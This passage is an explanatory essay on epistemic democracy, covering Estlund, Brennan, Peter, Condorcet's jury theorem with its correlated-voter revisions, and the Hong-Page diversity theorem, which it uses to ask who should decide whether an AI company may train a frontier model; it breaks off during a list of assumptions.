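# Epistemic democracy and AI strategy: can inclusive deliberation serve both truth and legitimacy?

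## What epistemic democracy claims

Epistemic democracy is a family of views in political theory on which democracy owes its authority at least partly to its tendency to reach correct or good decisions. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.) Aristotle compared a deliberating crowd to a feast to which many people bring dishes, which can be better than a dinner provided by one host. Rousseau, Condorcet, John Stuart Mill and John Dewey each had a version of the idea, and its present-day defenders include Elizabeth Anderson, Robert Goodin and Hélène Landemore. Some opponents think democracy is valuable because it treats people as equals, regardless of how good its decisions are. Others share the concern for good decisions but doubt that voters are the right people to make them.

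For example, these camps would differ on whether an AI company may train its most capable model yet if the company says its safeguards against serious harm are adequate.

Whether to run an AI model depends partly on how likely its safeguards are to fail, which is a technical question about the model, the tests and the people who might misuse it. It also depends on how much risk is acceptable, and for whose benefit, which is a value question that no test of the model can settle. Even if everyone agreed that the chance of a disaster was one in ten thousand, a patient hoping for a new drug and a worker expecting to lose her job could disagree about whether to run the model. A third question is who may decide: the company, a regulator, a legislature, a panel of citizens or the whole electorate. Someone could know the exact probability of failure and have excellent judgement about risk, and still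 have no right to decide for everyone else.

Two groups that work on AI have reason to hope that inclusive decisions also tend to be better ones. Longtermists hold that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, and some of them build AI tools that help people and institutions find out what is true, known as AI for epistemics. They most fear a mistake that nobody can undo, with human extinction as the extreme case. Organisers of participatory projects try to give the people whom AI affects a direct say over it, through assemblies, online deliberation or public input to developers. They fear decisions in which those people had no part. If inclusive decisions do tend to be better, each group has a reason to support the other's aim and an answer to its own critics, who suspect longtermists of wanting rule by an intellectual elite and participatory organisers of wanting to settle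 engineering questions by vote.

Legitimacy is the standing of a decision or authority that gives people reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. The philosopher David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) separates two ideas that this definition combines. It defines authority as the moral power to give people duties by issuing commands, and legitimacy as the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing those commands, owing to the process that produced them. On these definitions, a state lacks authority if its tax law leaves nobody with a duty to pay, and acts illegitimately if it does wrong in jailing people who refuse. A company facing a ban on AI training would want to know both whether it ought to comply and whether the state may force it to.

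### Hannon's two theses

In *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, Michael Hannon divides epistemic democracy into two claims that people often conflate. The normative thesis is that democratic procedures must have epistemic value to be legitimate or justified. The descriptive thesis is that they do have it, meaning that they tend to track the truth. A person can accept both, only one, or neither.

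| | Democracy tends to track the truth | Democracy does not tend to track the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy requires epistemic value** | Epistemic democrat: democracy is legitimate because it decides well | Likely epistocrat: power should go to a more reliable system |
| **Legitimacy does not require epistemic value** | Proceduralist who grants that democracy decides well but rests nothing on it | Proceduralist who thinks that democracy decides badly and is legitimate all the same |

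Epistocracy is rule by those judged more likely to decide correctly. Proceduralism is the view that a fair procedure makes a decision legitimate, whatever its quality. Suppose a fair national vote lets a company train its AI model. Proceduralists will call the decision legitimate, though they may disagree about whether it was wise. Epistemic democrats will also call it legitimate, but because they think such votes tend to produce correct decisions, and they would have to reconsider if they learned otherwise. Hannon sets aside the view that democracy is useful for reasons unrelated to truth, such as keeping the peace. He is himself drawn to procedural defences of democracy, and wants only to defend epistemic democrats against objections he thinks are unfair.

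The grid leaves out degree. Someone can accept that democracy tracks the truth fairly well and still prefer epistocracy, because a smaller, better-informed body might track it better. Epistemic democrats who want to keep votes for all therefore need a further argument. Landemore argues that inclusive procedures give a society its best chance of deciding rightly. Estlund allows that some other body might decide better, but looks for a reason not to put it in charge.

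### A standard outside the procedure

Anyone who says that a vote tends to track the truth assumes an independent standard, a measure of whether a decision is right that does not depend on how people reached it. This assumption is unproblematic for the question of whether the company's safeguards will hold, because voting does not change the answer. Many people are uneasy with the idea that there is a right answer about how much risk is worth taking. They suspect that it commits them to moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anybody thinks.

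In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund requires truth only in a very thin sense: if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Anyone who thinks anything is unjust already accepts that much. His earlier *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) makes a more useful point about what "independent" means. An independent standard is logically independent of the actual procedure that produced the decision, but it may still depend on an imagined one. So even if justice is entirely a human construction, consisting in whatever free and equal citizens would agree on after a full and reasoned discussion, a real vote that is hurried and swayed by money can still get it wrong. Estlund reads the political philosopher Joshua Cohen this way, since Cohen defines legitimate outcomes by an ideal agreement among equals and wants real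 institutions to mirror that ideal. In the company's case, the acceptable level of risk might be the level that everyone exposed to it would agree to under those ideal conditions.

Someone who thinks value questions are pure taste, with no better or worse answers, cannot be an epistemic democrat about them, but could still be one about whether AI safeguards will fail. Most epistemic democrats ask which procedures would find the right answer without saying what that answer is, much as a scientist can defend the design of an experiment before seeing the result.

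### Why not flip a coin?

Proceduralists often locate the value of democracy in its fairness, meaning that each adult has an equal chance to influence the outcome. Estlund replies that flipping a coin to choose among the same candidates and proposals would be just as fair but plainly worse. Every citizen would have the same chance of changing the result, which is zero. If fairness were the source of democracy's authority, a coin flip would have as much authority as a vote, but almost nobody believes that. He explains that people expect voters' views to contain some intelligence, perhaps not much, but more than a coin flip does.

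Adding discussion does not solve the proceduralist's problem. Citizens could deliberate and then choose at random among the proposals that anyone still supported, and this would be no less fair than a vote. If proceduralists reply that discussion is meant to let the better reasons win, then, as Estlund points out, they are judging reasons by a standard outside the procedure, which makes them epistemic democrats.

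This argument defeats anyone who rests democracy on fairness alone, though he admits that perhaps no theorist has ever held so bare a view. Proceduralists can answer that voting, unlike a coin flip, tends to pick what most people think best. He replies that fairness gives no reason to let a proposal's chances rise with its support. He is right about fairness, but his reply doesn't answer proceduralists who also value people's having a hand in the rules they live under, which a coin flip would take away. The argument is also stronger for some decisions than for others. A coin flip might do for choosing between two decent tunes for a national anthem, but not for deciding whether the company's safeguards are good enough, because there is evidence on that question and a coin flip makes no use of it.

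Estlund's reasoning leads him to consider an odd scheme he calls Queen for a Day, in which a lottery picks one citizen to make each decision. It is fair, and it does better than a coin flip so long as most people judge better than chance. He knows of no strong moral argument for preferring ordinary voting to it, so the choice between them depends on whether voting performs better. He refuses to call the scheme undemocratic merely because it involves no vote, and notes that Athens and Renaissance Florence chose some of their decision-makers by lot.

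### Legitimate and wrong

Estlund rejects the view that a decision is legitimate if and only if it is correct, which he calls the correctness theory and attributes to Rousseau. He gives three objections. First, the theory is too demanding, because it would deny legitimacy to the many mistaken laws that even a decent democracy passes. Second, it requires judgements about which voters are competent, and these are as open to dispute as any claim to be a moral expert. Third, it demands the wrong kind of submission from outvoted citizens. Rousseau told them to conclude that they had been in error, but Estlund thinks they may obey while still believing that the majority was wrong.

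He supports this with a thought experiment. A deck of 1,000 cards has a moral statement on each, and you accept on good evidence that 999 of them are true. You cut the deck and read that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible, a matter on which you had no firm opinion. He doubts that you now have a good reason to believe it. A person might say that the statement is almost certainly true but that she is still not prepared to make that judgement herself. He adds that this attitude apparently makes no sense for factual judgements, and the two parts of the company's decision differ in this way. A citizen who learns that a forecasting method has been right about safeguards 999 times in 1,000 ought to believe its next forecast, but if she learns that some procedure is nearly infallible about how much risk is acceptable, she might reasonably go on thinking the risk too high.

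Estlund models his own position, epistemic proceduralism, on the jury trial. A proper verdict binds people even when it is mistaken: a jailer may not free a convict he privately thinks innocent, and a vigilante may not punish someone a jury has acquitted. But verdicts would not have this force if trials did not tend to convict the guilty and spare the innocent. Testimony, cross-examination and deliberation give the procedure its epistemic value, and each verdict gets its authority from the procedure. On this account, democratic laws bind in the same way, because they come from a procedure that does better than chance and is the best, or close to it, among those that can be justified to people in the right way. Citizens never consented to this authority, but Estlund argues that it would be wrong of them to refuse, and that a wrongful refusal leaves them as bound as if they had consented.

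So if a legislature decides after open debate to let the company train its model, citizens who think the decision reckless have no right to sabotage the data centre, but they may keep calling the decision reckless. This obligation has limits, since a law can be too unjust to bind anyone. It is harder to say whether a law that lets a company gamble with everybody's life is that unjust. The jury analogy gives little help here, because a wrong verdict affects one defendant and an appeal may correct it.

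The procedure needs some reliability, but only a modest amount. Estlund expects it to come from discussion under favourable conditions: every adult may take part, people address justice rather than their group's advantage, they weigh arguments regardless of who makes them, and their life experiences vary. Real democracies often fall short of these conditions, but Estlund replies that a standard can be sound even if people probably won't meet it, as long as they could. That may be true, but his defence then applies to an actual state only to the extent that the state comes close to meeting the conditions.

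### Qualified points of view

Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what should be decided, but he denies that this gives them the right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what is best for a patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Political authority mostly lacks such consent, so it needs a justification instead, and Estlund requires that justification to be acceptable to all qualified points of view.

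"Qualified" is a deliberately minimal standard. Objections do not count if they come from people who are crazy or vicious, or who think that their race should rule the others. But a point of view does not have to be true to count. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, atheists may reject laws that rest on Catholic doctrine alone, and their objection counts even though they are mistaken.

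The hardest case for this requirement is Mill's proposal to give everyone a vote and the educated more than one. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), grants that education helps a population rule itself wisely, and even that denying this would be unreasonable. But he argues that a reasonable person can deny that the educated part of an actual population would rule more wisely than the whole, because educated people may share other traits that cancel the benefit. This is called the demographic objection. *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), a blog post, gives the usual survey pattern, in which white people tend to know more about politics than Black people, the rich more than the poor, and men more than women.

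An epistocrat can try to correct for that by drawing, from the educated, a sample that matches the population in race, class and gender, and then in religion when a critic raises it. But the sample might still contain too many racists, whom no realistic test would find, or have some distorting trait that nobody has thought of. Estlund's example is that the highly educated could turn out to be more sexually frustrated, and therefore more puritanical as rulers. The objector does not have to show that any such trait exists, only that the suspicion is reasonable given how ruling classes have behaved in the past.

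A panel of AI researchers with the power to approve the company's training run would face the same doubt. People who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them, and may be fonder of the technology than the public is. Even if this does not distort their judgement, a citizen who suspects that it does is neither crazy nor vicious. On Estlund's test, that is enough to deny the panel the authority to decide, though it could still advise.

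The test depends on which objections qualify, and he never gives a general account of that. It may also exclude too much, because a reasonable person can object to almost any arrangement, including democracy. He replies that in a democracy the majority rules the minority on each question, whereas unequal votes put some people formally and permanently under others. Landa and Pevnick (2019) think the choice is less stark, arguing that a well-functioning representative democracy itself produces epistocratic rule, through mechanisms that avoid both the demographic objection and the objection from disagreement.

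### Brennan's case for epistocracy

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) starts with the people subject to political decisions. He argues that nobody should have to be operated on by an incompetent surgeon, and he sees no reason to be more tolerant of incompetent voters. Under his competence principle, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through decisions made incompetently or by incompetent or morally unreasonable people.

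He too argues from juries. One jury ignores the trial and convicts anyway, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third convicts a defendant for being Muslim. He argues that none of these verdicts binds the defendant, even if it happens to be correct or the same jurors decided other cases well. Similarly, a doctor who picks a drug by reading the letters in a witch doctor's alphabet soup wrongs the patient even when the drug works. Governments also impose momentous decisions by force, so the principle covers officials and the voters who choose them.

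Brennan avoids the expert/boss fallacy because he argues that the ignorant and the unreasonable should not be bosses, not that the knowledgeable should be. He proposes a voter exam, like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. For the sake of argument, he concedes that no such exam could satisfy every qualified point of view, and asks whether the exam or universal suffrage is the smaller injustice. Voting-age laws also draw a line that reasonable people can reject, because some seventeen-year-olds would vote better than many adults, yet few people regard this as a grave wrong. He argues that an exam would be about as bad as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as bad as enforcing the verdicts of juries that everyone knows to be incompetent.

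The voting-age comparison is the stronger part of this argument, because defenders of universal suffrage must explain why they accept an imperfect age limit but not an imperfect exam. They can say that everyone grows out of childhood, so an age limit doesn't place any class of adults below the rest. Brennan answers that almost anyone willing to study could pass the exam. If members of oppressed groups failed more often, he would blame the earlier injustice that held them back, as one would if few of them became surgeons.

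The jury half is weaker. Courts throw out a verdict based on evidence about that jury in that trial, and elections seldom produce such evidence. Courts also draw ordinary adults by lot, dismiss some for bias, and rely on the trial to make the rest competent enough, without testing their knowledge of social science. This is closer to Estlund's use of the analogy than to Brennan's.

He cites the economist Bryan Caplan's research on systematic errors in voters' beliefs about economics, and work by Andrew Healy showing that voters punish incumbents for bad weather. But he allows that a party in power could take control of the exam, and that nobody knows how well one would work. He therefore suggests a trial in a single American state, such as New Hampshire, which he considers suitably uncorrupt. Critics doubt that even honest screening would improve decisions. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic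 Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that choosing voters for their observed competence will often produce a biased electorate. *Rethinking the epistemic case against epistocracy* points to the obstacles that privilege itself creates to knowledge, and to what public deliberation loses when a state labels disadvantaged people incompetent.

Brennan defends the competence principle partly on the ground that nobody may expose others to undue risk by deciding carelessly. This reasoning also counts against the company, because a board that approves a training run based on poor tests exposes others to such risk, however much its members know about AI.

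### Peter's pure epistemic proceduralism

Estlund and Brennan both suppose that there is a right answer for citizens to find. Fabienne Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, thinks that legitimacy should not depend on there being one. In her view, a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that meets certain conditions of political and epistemic fairness, whatever the quality of the outcome.

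Peter gives two reasons for her view. First, people reasonably disagree about which state of society is best, and respecting that disagreement means treating them as agents who help judge the alternatives, instead of as patients whose welfare someone else can look after. Second, she draws on the economist Amartya Sen's claim that democracy has a constructive function, in that even the idea of what people need takes shape through public discussion. Her view is epistemic because citizens learn from one another in the process, and purely procedural because legitimacy doesn't depend on any outside standard. Estlund's account is closer to what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, as in a criminal trial, where there is a correct result and the procedure is judged partly by how often it reaches it. Peter objects that such an account tends to treat lasting dissent as somebody's error,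 when continued argument may reveal a poorly understood problem.

Peter's view suits the question of acceptable risk rather well. Many of the people whom the company's model would affect have never considered what they would be willing to risk for it, and they might find out only by arguing with others. The view is a poor fit for the safeguards, because a discussion in which everyone had a fair hearing could leave most people believing that the safeguards will hold, and they could fail the next day. Peter can call that belief false, but on her view a procedure's poor record of spotting such failures doesn't count against the legitimacy of its decisions unless the record reveals some unfairness in how people were heard.

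Her later work gives facts and evidence a larger role. In *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, Peter (2016) raises the problem that truth-seeking gives no reason to hold a vote when somebody already knows the right decision. In a 2023 book she defends the Epistemic Accountability conception, on which legitimacy depends both on respect for the will of citizens and on how decision-makers respond to evidence about what there is most reason to do. One of her examples is an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change. The same criticism would apply to a government that approved the company's plan after a fair vote despite strong evidence that the safeguards would fail.

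## Condorcet's jury theorem: when majorities are reliable

The oldest exact argument for Hannon's descriptive thesis, that democratic procedures tend to track the truth, comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter sincerely votes for the answer she believes is right, and each has the same probability p, greater than one half, of picking the right answer. Theorists call p the voter's competence. Suppose also that one voter's error does not make another's more likely, a condition called independence. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows.

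With an odd number of voters n, which avoids ties, the number of correct votes follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of a correct majority is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k people vote correctly, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. If three voters each have competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

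| Competence of each voter | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.979 |
| 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.367 | 0.156 |

In the lower row, each voter does only slightly worse than a coin flip, but a majority vote of 101 such voters is wrong more than 80% of the time.

The theorem's result for large groups follows from the law of large numbers. If voters judge independently and each has the same probability of being correct, the share of correct votes approaches that probability as the group grows. If the probability is 0.6, the share settles near 60%, so the majority is almost certainly right. If it is 0.45, the share settles near 45%, so the majority is almost certainly wrong.

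To see why each enlargement helps, add two voters to a group of 2m + 1. They can change the result only if the group was one vote apart and both of them side with the losers. They rescue a wrong majority if both are right and spoil a correct one if both are wrong, and the net gain is

$$\binom{2m+1}{m}\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

If each voter independently has probability p = 0.6 of being right, going from one voter to three raises the probability that the majority is right from 0.600 to 0.648, a gain of 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048. The last factor is 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so adding two voters would then make the majority less reliable.

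If a group is large, its majority can be reliable even when each voter is only slightly better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that 100,000 voters with competence 0.51 reach a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987. A modern democracy would then be practically infallible on any factual question with two answers. Since no democracy is, they conclude that something is wrong with the theorem's premises.

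### Competence

An election result does not show whether voters' average competence is above or below one half. If voters in a large electorate err independently, the correct option's share of the vote will be close to their average competence. Goodin observes that a vote of 60 to 40 therefore implies an average competence of either 0.6 or 0.4. Estlund, who rejects the competence condition, considers the theorem "too shaky a basis" for a defence of democracy.

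The wording of the question also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a climate panel that must say whether the temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Most members will do well on such questions, because claims this precise are usually false and the members will usually say no. But when the claim is true, they will probably still say no, since the evidence fits 2.2 and 2.4 about as well. People can therefore be competent on average but incompetent when the unlikely answer is right.

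Real voters also differ in competence. The conclusion about very large groups still holds if average competence stays above one half by some margin, but adding voters no longer always helps. Suppose that two people with competence 0.6 join one with 0.9. The majority of the three is right with probability 0.792, so she did better alone. It would take about forty voters at 0.6, deciding without her, to match her. If these figures were known, the most reliable rule would weight each independent vote by log(p/(1 − p)) instead of counting all votes equally. Her weight would be about 2.2 and each of the others' about 0.4, so her vote would always decide the outcome.

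Defenders of equal votes have two replies. First, if the larger group is a fresh random draw from the population, instead of the old group plus weaker recruits, every seat has the same expected competence, and adding seats makes the majority more reliable again. Second, nobody knows who the 0.9 voter is, and any proxy, such as a university degree, may pick the wrong people. This reply is weaker on questions where people have track records. Enlarging a group can also make its members less competent, because one voter among millions has much less reason to study the evidence than one juror among twelve.

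### More than two options

Few political decisions involve only two options. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) prove a version of the theorem for plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins. Each voter can be right less than half the time, as long as they are more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one.

Suppose that there are three options, and that voters choose the right one with probability 0.4 and the wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. The right option comes first with probability 0.410 among 11 voters, 0.692 among 101 and 0.965 among 1,001. Most people vote for a wrong option, but their votes are split between two. If the stronger wrong option gained 0.10 from the weaker one, it would have 0.45, and a large electorate would almost always choose it. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore affect whether a large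 electorate tends to choose the right option or a wrong one, for instance by offering two versions of the right plan and one of a popular wrong one. A very small advantage also becomes reliable only in a very large group. If the probabilities are 0.34 for the right option and 0.33 for each wrong one, a group of 1,001 still chooses the right option less than half the time.

### Sincere votes

People who all want the right result may still have a reason to vote against their own judgement. The best-known case is a twelve-person jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote makes a difference only if the other eleven have all voted to convict. So a juror who privately thinks the defendant innocent might still vote to convict, reasoning that if her vote matters, the other eleven have seen evidence of guilt. If every juror reasons like this, the verdict no longer reflects what each of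 them knows.

The incentive to vote strategically matters more in committees than in elections. In a large electorate, the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight preference for voting sincerely outweighs the expected gain from doing otherwise. Changing the voting rule or holding a discussion before the vote can often make sincere voting rational again.

Voters can also depart from the condition by voting for their own interests. Majority voting can then find the option that serves most people's interests, if they judge those interests well enough. But it counts only how many people gain or lose, not how much. A majority that expects slightly cheaper medicines from the AI company's model could outvote a minority that expects to lose its livelihood.

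### One report, many readers

Secret ballots and a ban on discussion don't make voters independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and doesn't let them talk to each other. They all read the same bank balance sheets, which make the banks look much healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. If one economist is wrong, the most likely explanation is that the data are misleading, which makes the others more likely to be wrong too. The weather could also make their errors correlated if it gave them all headaches.

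In the simplest case, citizens vote on whether the AI company's safeguards will hold, and all they know comes from one safety report, which is right 70% of the time. If everyone follows the report, the group is right 70% of the time, regardless of its size.

It makes little difference if voters also make mistakes of their own. Say that each has an 80% chance of understanding the report and otherwise votes the opposite way. One voter is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If M is the probability that most of the group understands the report, the majority is right with probability

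$$0.7M + 0.3(1-M)$$

The majority's probability of being right is 0.658 with three voters, 0.695 with 11 and 0.700 with 101. It never goes any higher, because adding voters cancels out individual misreadings of the report but doesn't correct errors in the report itself. Condorcet's formula, applied to voters who are each right with probability 0.62, would give 101 voters about a 99% chance of reaching the right answer.

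Adding two more reports would improve this group's accuracy more than adding a million more readers. If there were three reports, each right 70% of the time and independent of the others, voters who followed the majority of the three would be right 78.4% of the time.

### The revised theorems

Dietrich and Spiekermann revise the theorem to allow for such shared influences. They define a "problem" as the question together with every circumstance that affects several voters at once, including the public evidence, popular theories and the weather. Once the problem is fixed, votes are independent, because everything that could correlate them is held constant. But voters' competence now depends on the problem. They do better than chance on easy problems, where the shared circumstances point towards the truth, and worse than chance on difficult ones, where the circumstances mislead.

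Average competence is then a poor guide to how reliable a majority is. In one of their examples, half the problems are easy and half are difficult, and each voter has a 0.99 chance of being right on an easy problem and a 0.49 chance on a difficult one. A single voter is right 74% of the time, and a group of 101 about 71% of the time. A very large group is right only 50% of the time, because it almost always gets the easy problems right and the difficult ones wrong.

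To exclude such cases they assume that competence tends to exceed one half. This means that a competence of 0.6 is at least as common across problems as 0.4, a competence of 0.8 at least as common as 0.2, and so on. Larger groups then do better, as Condorcet thought, but the probability of a correct majority approaches

$$\Pr\left(p > \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 \Pr\left(p = \tfrac12\right)$$

which is the probability that the problem is easy plus half the probability that it is neutral. In another of their examples, competence takes the values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 35%, 20%, 10% and 5%. One such voter is right 57% of the time. No electorate of such voters gets beyond 65%, and a group of 101 already comes within half a percentage point of that.

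Condorcet's two conditions, that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, do not hold at the same time, except in unusual cases such as laboratories that can run fresh independent experiments without limit. Holding more circumstances fixed makes votes less correlated, but it also makes it more certain that some combinations of those circumstances mislead nearly everyone.

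Goodin and Spiekermann's book *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018) explains the limit differently. They imagine an ideal judge, the Best Responder, who draws the best conclusion from the available evidence. If each voter is more likely than not to agree with this judge, and voters are independent given the judge's conclusion, the majority of a large electorate will almost certainly vote as the judge would. The majority is then about as reliable as the best possible use of the evidence allows. Few individuals use evidence that well, though the evidence itself may still be poor.

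The revised theorems give education and discussion a larger role than Condorcet's does. In his version, adding voters makes up for low competence as long as competence is above one half. In the newer ones, raising competence on a difficult problem from 0.49 to 0.51 takes a huge electorate from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right, which adding voters cannot do.

### How much dependence is too much

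Suppose that each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise follows her own judgement, which is correct with probability p. When the leader is wrong, she votes correctly only if she doesn't copy and also judges well, which has probability (1 − π)p. A large electorate overrules a mistaken leader only if this probability exceeds one half, so π must be below 1 − 1/(2p). *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) credits this threshold to Goodin and Spiekermann. When p is 0.6, the threshold is one in six. If voters copy more often than that, a large electorate is right only when the leader is right.

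Karge also shows that if the leader and voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is π². When π is one in six, the correlation is just under 0.03, which would be easy to miss.

Larger correlations can do less harm. *Odds Law*, a paper on how groups solve problems reliably, *Odds Law* (2026), uses a standard formula on which n voters with correlation γ count for only n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, as measured by how much their vote share varies. At a correlation of 0.1 that is never more than ten. But it also proves that the probability of error in a very large group equals the probability that shared circumstances push its members below one half. If that never happens, correlation slows the approach to certainty without preventing it. A single correlation figure therefore says little about whether a majority can be trusted. (It matters for panels of AI advisers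 too, whose unanimous errors become far more common with correlation in the simulations of *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026).)

How widely each influence reaches also matters. If a thousand local newspapers err independently, the electorate still has a thousand independent sources, even if every reader believes her own paper. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, simulate voters who begin with no information and then copy, or sometimes contradict, the people they meet, including a few leaders who never change their minds. When a few well-connected people dominate the network, votes are more alike and majorities are less accurate than when people deal mainly with their neighbours, which keeps errors local. In the fully mixed groups they simulate, copying and contradicting one another can make the majority less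 accurate than if everyone had listened only to the leaders. The simulated voters never exchange reasons, so the results apply to imitation rather than debate.

In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) consider people who may pass their votes to someone they trust before a public report appears, which may be accurate or misleading. They prove that choosing delegates by average competence can make the outcome worse. In an example with invented figures, one kind of delegate is right with probability 0.9 if the report is accurate and 0.45 if it misleads, while a second kind is right with probability 0.6 either way. If accurate and misleading reports are equally likely, the first kind has the better average, 0.675 against 0.6. But a large assembly of the second kind is almost always right, while one of the first kind is right only about half the time,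 because most of its members are usually wrong when the report misleads.

### Pooling evidence by discussion

Discussion could raise the ceiling on a majority's accuracy if people hold different pieces of evidence, but it can also mislead them. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, model discussion as a process in which anyone who disagrees with the current majority discloses the evidence for her own side. In their example, five pieces of evidence favour the better option and four favour the worse one, and each of three people knows three pieces. Two people support the better option. The third discloses two pieces that favour the worse one, and the other two people change their minds, so the group unanimously supports the worse option.

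Bauer and Haret find better results in very large groups. The majority starts out right but may switch as dissenters disclose their evidence. If enough supporters of the better option remain, they become the dissenters and disclose their own evidence. Nearly all the evidence is then public, so they are likely to win the group back. However, Bauer and Haret define the better option as the one with more evidence in its favour, so in their model the full evidence always favours the better option. Discussion that brings out all the evidence can make a group as reliable as that evidence, but no more reliable.

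*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) describes how a majority can be much less reliable than the theorem predicts. If one piece of information spreads easily and the others do not, nearly everyone relies on that piece, and the others have little effect on the vote.

### Voters who abstain when unsure

Competence would also rise if people who were likely to be wrong abstained. In Karge (2026), *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, group members answer a series of practice questions, learn after each whether they were right, and revise their estimates of their own competence. A member with no initial opinion of her ability who gets three right and two wrong should be about 65% confident that she is more likely to be right than wrong. She then votes on the real question if the rule requires 50% confidence, and abstains if it requires 75%. Karge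 proves that the probability that the majority of those voting is right approaches certainty as the group grows, even though members differ in ability.

Abstention by less reliable members relies on feedback from many similar questions, which shows members how reliable they are, and on members judging independently. Members who have learned from easy questions that they are reliable will vote confidently on a difficult one, and a misleading report will lead them into the same error. Abstention therefore helps far more with incompetence than with shared error.

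Strnad studies online organisations whose members may hold many votes each. He finds that casting only some of those votes compares well with delegating them, and that persuading more people to vote can make decisions much worse. But he assumes that voters know exactly how reliable their information is, and few voters in a national election do.

### Experts can use the theorem too

Condorcet's formula applies to any group, so an epistocrat can use it for experts too. Eleven experts with competence 0.7 reach a correct majority with probability 0.92, compared with 0.74 for 1,001 citizens with competence 0.51. If everyone errs independently, a large enough group of citizens outperforms the eleven experts, and 100,000 citizens are almost certain to reach a correct majority.

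The electorate's great advantage in this comparison is its size, and shared evidence removes most of that advantage. In the safety report example, eleven people already come within half a percentage point of the ceiling on accuracy, so adding ten million voters improves accuracy by less than that. A small panel could then be more accurate than the whole electorate by reading better reports, or more of them.

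A democrat can answer that experts often have the same training and trust the same data, as the economists of 2007 did, so their errors coincide more than other people's. Citizens with varied sources might then do better, though each is less competent. But this argument supports large, competent and varied groups, and a state could assemble one without giving everyone a vote, for example by selecting ten thousand people from many professions by examination. Anyone who failed could still object to being ruled by those who passed, but the objection would have to rest on something like Estlund's requirement that rule be acceptable to all qualified points of view, because the theorem gives no one a right to vote.

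## The "diversity trumps ability" theorem

Democrats who reply that experts think too much alike can draw on a second theorem. Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) sets out conditions under which a randomly chosen team does better than a team of the best individuals. Their theorem is about finding better options, such as a more efficient engine, whereas Condorcet's is about choosing among options already on the ballot.

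Hong and Page imagine an employer who tests 1,000 applicants, all of them capable, with scores from 60% to 90%. The employer can hire the 20 people who scored highest after the top scorer, or 20 people at random. Hong and Page argue that the random 20 can be the better choice, because the top scorers tend to approach problems in the same way. By diversity they mean cognitive diversity, or differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. They think this may go along with differences in race, gender or age, but they warn that groups of mixed identity often have more conflict and less trust. Landemore later used the result to argue for giving legislative work to citizens chosen by lot.

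### How the model works

A problem is a set of states, each with a value. The states might be engine designs, for example, valued by their efficiency. A problem solver is a function that takes any starting state to the best state it can reach from there. The solver is stuck at any state it leaves unchanged. Its ability is the average value it reaches across all starting states.

The solvers in a team take turns. Each goes as far as it can, the next continues from that point, and the team stops only when it reaches a point where every member is stuck. Adding a solver therefore helps only if it can make progress from a point where the others cannot.

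*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Álvaro Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four states and three solvers.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 goes to | Solver 2 goes to | Solver 3 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 ends at b, b, d and d, so it averages 0.75. The other two average 0.6875 each. A thousand copies of solver 1 also average 0.75, because every copy gets stuck at b. But solvers 1 and 2 together reach d from every start. From a, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves to c, and then solver 1 moves to d.

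Romaniega adds that no team can outperform solver 1 in this example without including it. This is wrong on average value, the measure he and Hong and Page use. Solvers 2 and 3 together reach c from a, b and c, and average 0.8125. They do worse than solver 1 only when they start at c. So two weaker solvers can beat the best one, provided they get stuck in different places.

### Assumptions and proof

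The theorem needs more than this relay. Romaniega spells out eleven assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. All solvers share one value function, so they agree on which of any two states is better.
2. Exactly one state has the highest value.
3. No two states have the same value.
4. No solver ever moves to a worse state, so everyone stays at the best state on reaching it.
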